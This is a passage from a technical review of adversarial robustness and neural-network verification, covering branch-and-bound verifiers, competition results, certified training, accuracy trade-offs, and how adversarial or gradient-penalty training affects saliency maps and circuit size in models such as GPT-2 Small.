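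Verifiers automate these steps with a method called branch and bound. They compute a lower bound for the whole box, and if it isn't positive, they split an undecided neuron and bound each half. They repeat this until every branch has a positive bound or they find an adversarial example. A branch with a positive bound needs no more splitting, so a single calculation can verify a huge number of activation patterns.

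The strongest verifier in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors, which handle many branches at once. When an undecided neuron raises the score, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and αz works for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best final bound. It also includes each split in the linear bounds, so the bounds for a branch take into account whether the split neuron is on or off.

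The order in which a verifier splits neurons also affects its speed. Davis (2026) added lookahead to the choice of which neuron to split, and this consistently sped up the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools. The runner-up was vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools.

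The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. Some concern image classifiers, and others concern aircraft controllers, databases or power grids. A few of the benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
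| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The 67-million-parameter networks have only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The most informative image benchmarks are the ResNets with a few million parameters, where verifiers have 100 seconds per image. Their proposers trained these networks using linear bounds and removed the images that a basic version of the bounds could already verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual RobustBench budget on CIFAR-10.

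In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points on the 16 main benchmarks. It settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The benchmarks were becoming more varied, while the best tools were converging on the same method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks, where early verifiers took anywhere from seconds to days per problem and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

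A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It includes networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, so any supposed proof of robustness for them points to a bug. Even with a correct verifier, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong for a deployed network, because rounding can change the answer when an input lies extremely close to the decision boundary. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that changed the answer on one type of hardware but not on another. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly but do not penalise tiny discrepancies in the output.

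### What a single region can prove

Linear regions also allow a more geometric proof. At (2, 1), the nearest border of the right wedge is the line x₁ = x₂, which is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away in l2. The formula 2x₂ is valid at every point closer than that, and its decision boundary, x₂ = 0, is 1 away, so the answer cannot change within 0.71. The true radius is 1, but proving that requires checking the neighbouring wedge too.

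Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this reasoning into a theorem for networks of any depth. Let d_B be the distance from an input to the nearest border of its region, and d_D the distance to the decision boundary of the region's own formula. Both boundaries are flat, so each distance can be computed with the formula for a linear classifier. The smaller of the two is a certified radius, and if it is d_D, it is also the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. At (2, 0.5), d_B is 1.06 and d_D is 0.5, so the exact distance is 0.5.

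After ordinary training, linear regions are usually too small for this method. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, trained on German traffic signs, met the condition for an exact answer on only 1.1% of test images.

Polytope traversal extends the proof to neighbouring regions. Xu and colleagues start from the region that contains the input and flip one neuron at a time. A linear program checks whether each new pattern belongs to a real region inside the box. If so, the search finds the lowest score in that region and moves on to its neighbours, until no unvisited ones remain. A preliminary check discards every neuron whose border misses the box, which reduces the worst case from 2ᴺ patterns to 2ᵀ, where T is the number of borders that cross the box. At (2, 1) with ε = 0.9, only the line x₁ = x₂ crosses the box. The search visits the right wedge, where the lowest score is 0.2,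 and the top wedge, where it is 2.2.

Traversal needs no integer solver and, unlike branch and bound, lists every linear formula that applies near the input. These exact local formulas provide a form of interpretability. Traversal can also check other properties, such as whether the score always rises as a given input feature increases. Verifiers in general can bound how much an explanation changes.

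Traversal becomes slow when the box contains many regions. Xu and colleagues applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. For two of the three safety properties they tested, it identified every faulty network after visiting one region, but for the third, most of the faulty networks took up to 10,000. They also tested 50 handwritten digits on a network with 60 hidden neurons and no robustness training. When each pixel could change by 0.01, 11 of the digits had adversarial examples. At 0.05, the search often found an adversarial example in the starting region but sometimes visited more than 10,000 regions first.

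### Training networks that are easier to verify

If small regions obstruct proofs, training can enlarge them. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR):

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D counts as negative when the network misclassifies the example. The penalty is zero once both boundaries are at least their target distances from the training point. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest boundaries, since moving only the closest one at each step would be slow.

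With both targets set to 1 in l2, the example network has a penalty of 0.29 at (2, 1), all of it from the region border. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the x₁ − x₂ neuron moves the border out to a distance of 1.06, but it also changes the score in the region to 2x₂ − 0.5, which puts the decision boundary only 0.75 away. The penalty falls to 0.25, and the radius certified from a single region rises from 0.71 to 0.75. The true radius, however, shrinks from 1 to 0.75, so enlarging regions makes robustness easier to prove but does not necessarily increase it.

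Croce and colleagues compared the full penalty with a version that pushes away only the decision boundary, using networks with similar test error. On clothing images, the full penalty raised the average certified l2 radius of a network with one hidden layer from 0.31 to 0.50, but the average size of the perturbations that a strong attack needed fell from 1.30 to 0.85. In a network with ten hidden layers, the certified radius rose from 0.13 to 0.68, while the attack distance barely changed, from 1.15 to 1.18. The full penalty makes networks simpler in the sense that they have larger linear regions around the data, and the clearest benefit was a smaller gap between the certified radius and the attack distance.

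Larger regions also speed up general verifiers, because a neuron whose border lies outside the box is always on or always off inside it. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 handwritten digits, with l∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 and a limit of two minutes per digit. On a normally trained convolutional network, the solver took nearly 2,000 minutes, so it ran out of time on almost every digit. On networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the digits.

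For fully connected networks, large linear regions also make it possible to compute exact distances to the decision boundary, which can be used to check attacks. With MMR, the theorem gave the exact distance for 12,596 of 12,630 traffic signs. A standard l2 attack overestimated it by at least 10% on 2,330 of them, which confirms that testing with attacks overstates robustness. Computing the exact distances took about a tenth as long as the attack. For convolutional networks, however, the condition for an exact distance almost never held, even with MMR.

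ReLU stability training, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, targets undecided neurons directly with a penalty that encourages each neuron's total to keep the same sign throughout the allowed box. MMR targets them indirectly by moving the borders away. Stability depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. For example, the competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, for which the same property is harder to prove.

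On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, a stability-trained network was proved robust on 94.3% of test images. A network with the same architecture, trained with MMR and adversarial training, was proved robust on 96.4%, more than the 95.1% that the stability-trained network classified correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues measured the MMR result on 1,000 images and took the stability training result from Xiao and colleagues, who used the full test set. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the two methods were proved robust on almost the same share of images.

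### What provability costs in accuracy

Croce and colleagues show the trade-off involved in certification by comparing CIFAR-10 networks that share the same small convolutional architecture, with an l∞ budget of 2/255. Wong and Kolter's method trains the network directly on a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
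|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| ReLU stability | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% |
| MMR | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the adversarially trained network, it could be anywhere from 11.5% to 47.5%, so the network may well be robust even though the verifiers could not prove it. Methods designed for certification narrow the gap to between 1 and 6 percentage points, but they lose 10 to 14 points of accuracy on clean images compared with standard training, while adversarial training loses only 2.4.

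How much clean accuracy is lost depends on the task. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, MMR with adversarial training was within 0.3 points of standard training on clean images. On clothing images with the same budget, its clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 90.5% for standard training, and it certified 69.3% of the images. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a budget a quarter of the usual 8/255, and a larger budget leaves more neurons undecided. They also date from 2019 and come from networks with only four layers, so they don't reliably indicate the accuracy that certified training can reach today.

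## Does adversarial training make a network easier to interpret?

Adversarial training makes a network's input gradients easier to read, and there are good partial explanations of why. It is less certain that the clearer gradients show more accurately how the network decides. The most direct test of a network's internals, on a small language model, found a simpler mechanism only when the explanation had to be nearly complete. All of these results stem from a change in which patterns the network uses, and that change can reduce accuracy.

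### The price in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input value, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of these weak values matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time, because the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. A classifier trained only for accuracy therefore relies on the weak values.

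An attacker who can change every value by ε = 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. The same attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) when ε is at least 2η. The attack makes the weak values of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input. In 95% of cases x₁ is still +1, so the whole input looks like one of the rare −1 inputs whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier then correctly answers +1 only as often as it misclassifies those rare inputs. They make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% misclassifies at most a fifth of them, and its robust accuracy is at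 most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. A classifier with 96% accuracy could reach 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

It is unclear how closely photographs resemble this task. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. They found the same conflict between accuracy and robustness in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training did not. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, but adding more pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

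The effect of adversarial training on accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly on MNIST, because it worked like extra training data. On the full datasets it reduced accuracy, and larger perturbation budgets reduced it more.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain many weak values like these. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if that average stays above zero under the worst-case attack. In the task above, this average is 0.90 for x₁ before the attack and 0.84 after it. For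 each weak value, it is 0.03 before and −0.03 after, so each weak value is a useful but non-robust feature.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by building new training sets. To make a "robust" set, they started from a randomly chosen image for each original and adjusted its pixels until the two images produced similar activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new image kept the original's label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and substantial robustness on the unmodified test set. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

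For another training set, researchers perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well. When the new labels were chosen at random, the original images had no relation to them, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations. This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also help to classify real images.

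Not all adversarial examples rely on patterns that generalise. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran of adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing general, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they were as useful as ordinary ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

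A noisy saliency map may be accurate. If a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation of it will mean nothing to them either. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that make explanations tidier without changing the network hide features it uses. They argue that the network must be trained differently for its explanations to be both readable and faithful.

### Gradients that resemble the image

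Tsipras and colleagues compared the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Here "interpretable" means that the gradient can be read as a picture. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display.

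Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained the robust network with an l2 budget of 0.314 and used a budget of 4.7 for the attack. The standard network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original, but the robust network's often looked like real members of another class. They suggest that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore will depend on what people notice. They described these experiments as exploratory.

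Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave a geometric reason. They define the alignment between an image x and the gradient g of its score as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖.

For a linear classifier without a bias, the l2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary equals ‖x‖ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. So among images with the same norm, the gradient looks more like the image, up to sign, when the image is farther from the boundary.

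The same holds for two-class ReLU networks without biases, if the distance is computed with the linear formula for the region that contains x. In the two-neuron example network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 2), so the alignment is 2/2 = 1, which equals the certified radius found earlier. Biases break the equality. With the bias of 0.5 that moved the region's border, the alignment at (2, 1) is still 1, but the decision boundary is only 0.75 away.

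Etmann and colleagues tested the link on real networks by penalising the length of the loss gradient, which also increases robustness. By varying the penalty's strength, they obtained 16 networks for MNIST and seven versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

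Within a single network, the MNIST images farthest from a decision boundary also had the best-aligned gradients, but ImageNet images showed no visible correlation. A clear saliency map for one photograph is therefore not evidence that its classification is hard to attack, even though networks with clearer maps are more robust on the whole. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to nonlinearity, since an accurate ImageNet classifier cannot be close to linear. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability, because a black pixel has the value 0 and adds nothing to x · g even if the network depends on that pixel being black.

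### Gradients and the nearest boundary

A saliency map may be readable because it points toward the network's nearest decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary of the local linear formula, but that boundary may lie outside the region where the formula applies. At (3, 4) the example network computes x₁ + x₂, so the gradient is (1, 1) and both inputs seem equally important. The boundary of that formula, x₂ = −x₁, is 4.95 away. The network's nearest actual boundary is x₂ = 0, which is 4 away, so the shortest way to change the answer is to lower x₂ alone.

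Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argued that this mismatch is smaller in robust networks ("normal" here means perpendicular). Suppose that, between x and the nearest boundary, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most λ times the distance from x. Then the saliency map differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λ times the distance to the boundary. This bound is little more than the assumption applied at the boundary, so the argument depends on whether robust networks have a small λ in practice.

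For ResNet-50s on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured the l2 distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the closest adversarial example that several attacks found. The distance was 8.48 for the standard network, 1.61 for one trained with an l∞ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an l2 budget of 3. The trend supports their account, but adversarial training also shortens gradients, which could explain part of the drop because two short vectors are close together whatever their directions.

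Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the saliency fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The share was 47% for the standard network and 60% for the l2-trained one. If the direction of the nearest boundary explained the improvement, replacing the standard network's gradient with the gradient at that boundary should raise its share, but the share stayed at 47%. Adding up the gradients along the path from the boundary to the image raised it to 54%, still below the 60% from the robust network's plain gradient. The boundary account therefore explains at most part of the improvement, unless the attacks failed to find the true nearest boundaries. They note that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include too much background.

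Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, offer a related explanation. A standard network loses no accuracy if its decision boundary tilts along directions in which real images barely vary, but the tilt lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small step in those directions. They trained small ReLU networks on two narrow clouds of points in the plane. Standard training tilted the boundary in this way, and adversarial training removed more of the tilt as the allowed perturbation grew.

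For real images, Kim and colleagues trained a generative model to reconstruct each dataset and measured how far an adversarial example lay from its own reconstruction. The distances were smaller for adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, and smaller still when training used larger perturbations. The attacks on robust networks thus stayed closer to realistic images. Kim and colleagues present the link to tilted boundaries as a conjecture.

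### Why the maps become sparse

Training against l∞ attacks also brings most entries of the gradient close to zero, so the saliency map shows a few strong spots. In a linear classifier, this happens because an l∞ attack of size ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training acts like an l1 penalty on the weights, the standard way to make a linear model sparse.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses a single training step for one-layer models such as logistic regression. Let aᵢ be the average of xᵢy, which measures how strongly input i predicts the label. If the loss is convex and a group of inputs is independent of the rest once the label is known, the group's weights change on average by at most a constant times (a − ε), where a is the group's average strength in the direction of its current weights.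 In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak inputs have a = 0.03, so with ε = 0.06 the difference a − ε is negative and adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero. For x₁ the difference is 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84, so its weight can grow.

In these models, sparse weights lead to sparse explanations. Chalasani and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the input and multiplies the average by each input value's change from the baseline. In a one-layer model, an input with zero weight receives zero credit. They measured the sparsity of the explanations with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when all inputs receive equal credit, to nearly 1, when one input receives it all. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training plus an l1 penalty on the weights. Both columns of gains are relative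 to ordinary training without a penalty.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, l1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

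On the two tabular datasets, the models are logistic regressions, and the l1 penalty does about as well as adversarial training. On images, the models are deep, and an l1 penalty on the weights has very little effect. A deep network with many zero weights can still respond to every pixel, whereas adversarial training with an l∞ attack directly penalizes sensitivity to each pixel.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the explanation to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study two-class problems and an objective with three parts: the ordinary loss, ε times a term that measures how much an attack within the budget can move the score in the harmful direction, and λ times the sum of squared weights. Let the number of training examples and the number of neurons grow to infinity while ε and λ shrink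 to zero at the same rate. One allowed choice is n neurons for n examples, with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). They prove that the best networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a function f that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, the lowest value of

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ dμ(x) + α[f].

The integral is the average l1 norm of the gradient over the data distribution μ. The number α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is a measure of complexity, roughly the size of the smallest weights with which a very wide network can compute f.

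Penalising the l1 norm favours gradients concentrated on few inputs. Among gradients with an l2 norm of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, one that is nonzero at a single input value has an l1 norm of 1, and one spread evenly over all 3,072 values has an l1 norm of about 55. Under l2 attacks, the integral contains the l2 norm, which is the same for both gradients.

The theorem's objective matches the usual adversarial training only for special losses, and the result describes the best possible networks, which gradient descent may not find. The theorem also assumes that the data has a positive density everywhere in the input domain, which is not true of photographs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, only one function has the lowest expected loss under these assumptions, so the gradient term does not affect which function is chosen. It does matter for losses such as |f(x) − y|, when both classes are equally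 likely in some areas. The proof therefore supports the l1 explanation but does not establish it for the networks that people train.

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several l∞ budgets and five random seeds, and also examined existing ResNet-50s for ImageNet. As the budget rose, the average l1 norm of the gradient fell and the share of near-zero entries grew. Even small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy made the gradients sparser. Shrinking the whole gradient would also produce more near-zero entries, but they found the same trend with the Hoyer measure, which depends only on the relative sizes of the entries. By that measure, neither l2 adversarial training nor weight decay made gradients sparser, as the l1 explanation predicts. This is consistent with the pictures of Kim and colleagues, in which l∞ training gave sparse, broken-up maps and l2 training gave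 smoother, fuller ones.

### Are the clearer pictures truer?

A sharp image can have little to do with the network's decision. Kim and colleagues give the example of Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation to produce crisp images of objects. Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that this method partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network decides. Etmann and colleagues explain readable gradients by their resemblance to the input, so the gradients of robust networks could also look clear but have little to do with the decision.

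Kim and colleagues tested this by ranking the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by the size of the gradient, replacing the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant value, and training new networks on the result. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. They also tried replacing the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case a good ranking should preserve accuracy. They scored each test by the improvement over a random ranking.

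Networks trained against stronger attacks generally scored higher on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient of l2-trained networks when the low-ranked pixels were replaced. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked better than using the gradient alone. Rankings from l2-trained networks were somewhat better at finding important pixels, and those from l∞-trained networks were much better at finding unimportant ones.

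The clearer pictures therefore contain more information about the label. Kim and colleagues conclude that they also reflect the network's internal representation more accurately, but the tests do not quite show that, because they measure the accuracy of new networks trained on the damaged images, not of the network whose gradient supplied the ranking. A standard network may rely on faint patterns spread over the whole image. Its noisy gradient would then describe it correctly and still score badly, because a new network could learn the same patterns from the remaining pixels.

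Across training budgets, the networks with the highest accuracy on clean images had the lowest interpretability scores, again except in the l2 case. These networks were small, and the standard one reached only 73.6% accuracy, so the size of the trade-off may differ for modern models. On three of their five datasets, Chalasani and colleagues found gains in sparsity with an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

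Formal explanations avoid the doubt about faithfulness because a verifier proves them. Each is a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the network's answer however the other pixels change within a budget. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) compared two versions of a fully connected MNIST network on adversarial examples made for a different network. The standard version classified 23.66% of them correctly and the adversarially trained version 82.66%. The adversarially trained network also tended to have smaller explanations, but this almost restates its robustness, since an explanation can be empty if no change within the budget alters the answer. A small proven explanation shows which pixels an attacker would have to change, but not how the network uses them.

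### Inside a language model

The gradient describes how the output responds to the input, but interpretability researchers also want to know which internal parts carry out a task. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether adversarial training makes those parts easier to isolate in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model uses GELU, so the result concerns adversarial training in general more than ReLU networks.

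Elimadi continued training seven copies of the model on the same billion tokens of web text. One copy trained normally, and for the other six, part of the loss came from attacked inputs. Since text cannot change by tiny amounts, the ten-step attack altered the vectors that represent the tokens, by at most 5% to 10% of their average length. Four of the six passed a test for gradient masking, in which the ten-step attack had to do little more damage than a one-step attack. Elimadi chose the most robust of these four. The attack raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the normally trained copy.

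The comparison needs a task that both models perform equally well, so Elimadi used indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. However, on a task that requires a later year than one already mentioned, the robust model scored 0.442 and the standard model 0.671, so adversarial training reduced performance here as well.

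Elimadi then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of each model. The robust model had 1,196 features active at the relevant words of the name task, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower for the robust model. Related work connects both findings to reduced superposition.

Fewer features do not necessarily mean a smaller mechanism. To measure its size, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 other blocks) with 32,491 connections, and ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer. The test keeps the top k connections unchanged and gives every other connection the value it would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that remains, where 0% is its preference on the swapped prompt. The table gives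 the smallest k, from a coarse grid of values, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs about half of its connections to recover 95% of the behaviour, while the robust model needs 6%. To recover 70%, the robust model needs a larger share than the standard model. Elimadi doesn't count anything that recovers less than 85% as a circuit, since it reproduces too little of the behaviour.

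The robust model's advantage at high faithfulness is more reliable than the reversal at 70%. All six adversarially trained models needed 1,000 or 2,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. On a different body of web text, the robust model needed 2,000 connections at 95%, while the standard model needed 8,000. The robust model needed fewer connections at 70% on that text too. The grid makes the exact ratios uncertain, because a count of 1,000 means only that the true number lies between 512 and 1,000.

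The result covers one small model, one kind of attack and one task on which the models performed equally well. A smaller circuit also may not be readable. The robust model's circuit is still far larger than the quotation-mark circuit of Gao and colleagues, although their connections are single weights and Elimadi's are whole channels between components.

The search method might also explain the difference in circuit size. Elimadi's method uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, and these estimates are more accurate when the model responds smoothly. If adversarial training smooths the response, the method would rank the robust model's connections more accurately and find a smaller circuit, even if the standard model had an equally small one that the ranking missed. The robust model would still be easier to analyse with current tools, but measuring each connection's effect directly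 might close some of the gap.

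## Does training for interpretability make a network more robust?

Training a network to have small or well-directed input gradients makes it more robust, though usually less robust than adversarial training does. Much of the gain comes from making the gradients smaller, and readable gradients are often a by-product. For networks that are interpretable by design, such as concept bottleneck models, there is less evidence, and the results conflict.

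### Making the gradient small

The simplest method adds the size of the gradient to the training loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks to minimise

H + λ‖∇ₓH‖₂²,

where H is the usual cross-entropy loss, ∇ₓH is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed a similar penalty in 1992 to improve generalisation. To a first approximation, an l∞ attack with budget ε raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓH‖₁, so a network with small loss gradients should be harder to attack. Training needs no adversarial examples.

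The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, not of the score, so a network can reduce it just by scaling up its scores. In the two-neuron example network with a sigmoid output, the score at (2, 1) is 2 and the loss gradient for the answer "yes" has length 0.24. Multiplying every score by 10 shrinks that length to about 0.00000004, because the loss is almost flat when the sigmoid output is close to 1. The decision boundary is still exactly 1 away from the point, so the scaling masks the gradients without making the network more robust.

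A network can have small input gradients because it is overconfident, without being robust. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, produced gradients so small on MNIST that the fast gradient sign method left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when the attack used images perturbed to fool another network. The networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez don't seem to have become overconfident in this way, since they gave the classes they did not predict higher probabilities than the other networks did.

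Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their networks on three datasets of digits and letters. They chose λ so that accuracy on clean validation images was at least 97% of its usual level. The penalised networks were the most resistant to large perturbations built against other networks. Adversarial training with one-step attacks of size 0.3 sometimes did slightly better on perturbations up to that size. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and the accuracy tests used only one-step attacks. These results therefore can't show that the penalty matches adversarial training.

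The evidence on interpretability came from a study in which 11 people looked at images altered until a network misclassified them. On MNIST, people thought 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network looked most like the wrong digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. On house numbers, the shares were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, later tested the penalty at a larger scale. Finlay estimated it from differences in the loss between nearby inputs, which avoids differentiating the gradient itself. This allowed training robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Finlay reported that the method was competitive with adversarial training and did not mask gradients.

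The clearest comparison is in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which trains a Swin-B transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss gradient. This penalty matches the first-order effect of an l∞ attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
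| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty gives nearly the same clean accuracy as adversarial training and 92% of its robust accuracy, with 63% of the computation per batch. The gap in robust accuracy widens as the perturbation budget grows, as expected from a linear approximation that gets worse with distance. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the penalty's robustness, since AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

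The method failed on ReLU networks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. With GELU, the same network was about as accurate and robust as an adversarially trained one. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network's score jumps when a neuron switches on or off, so the penalty doesn't reflect how close a neuron is to switching. A smooth activation helped adversarial training only modestly.

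The penalised transformer also had readable gradients, which resembled the input image and looked much like those of an adversarially trained network. Penalising gradient size alone had therefore made the gradients readable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that concentrated gradients on the edges in each image without explicitly limiting their size. This improved robustness significantly, so something besides size must matter too.

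### Pointing the gradient in the right direction

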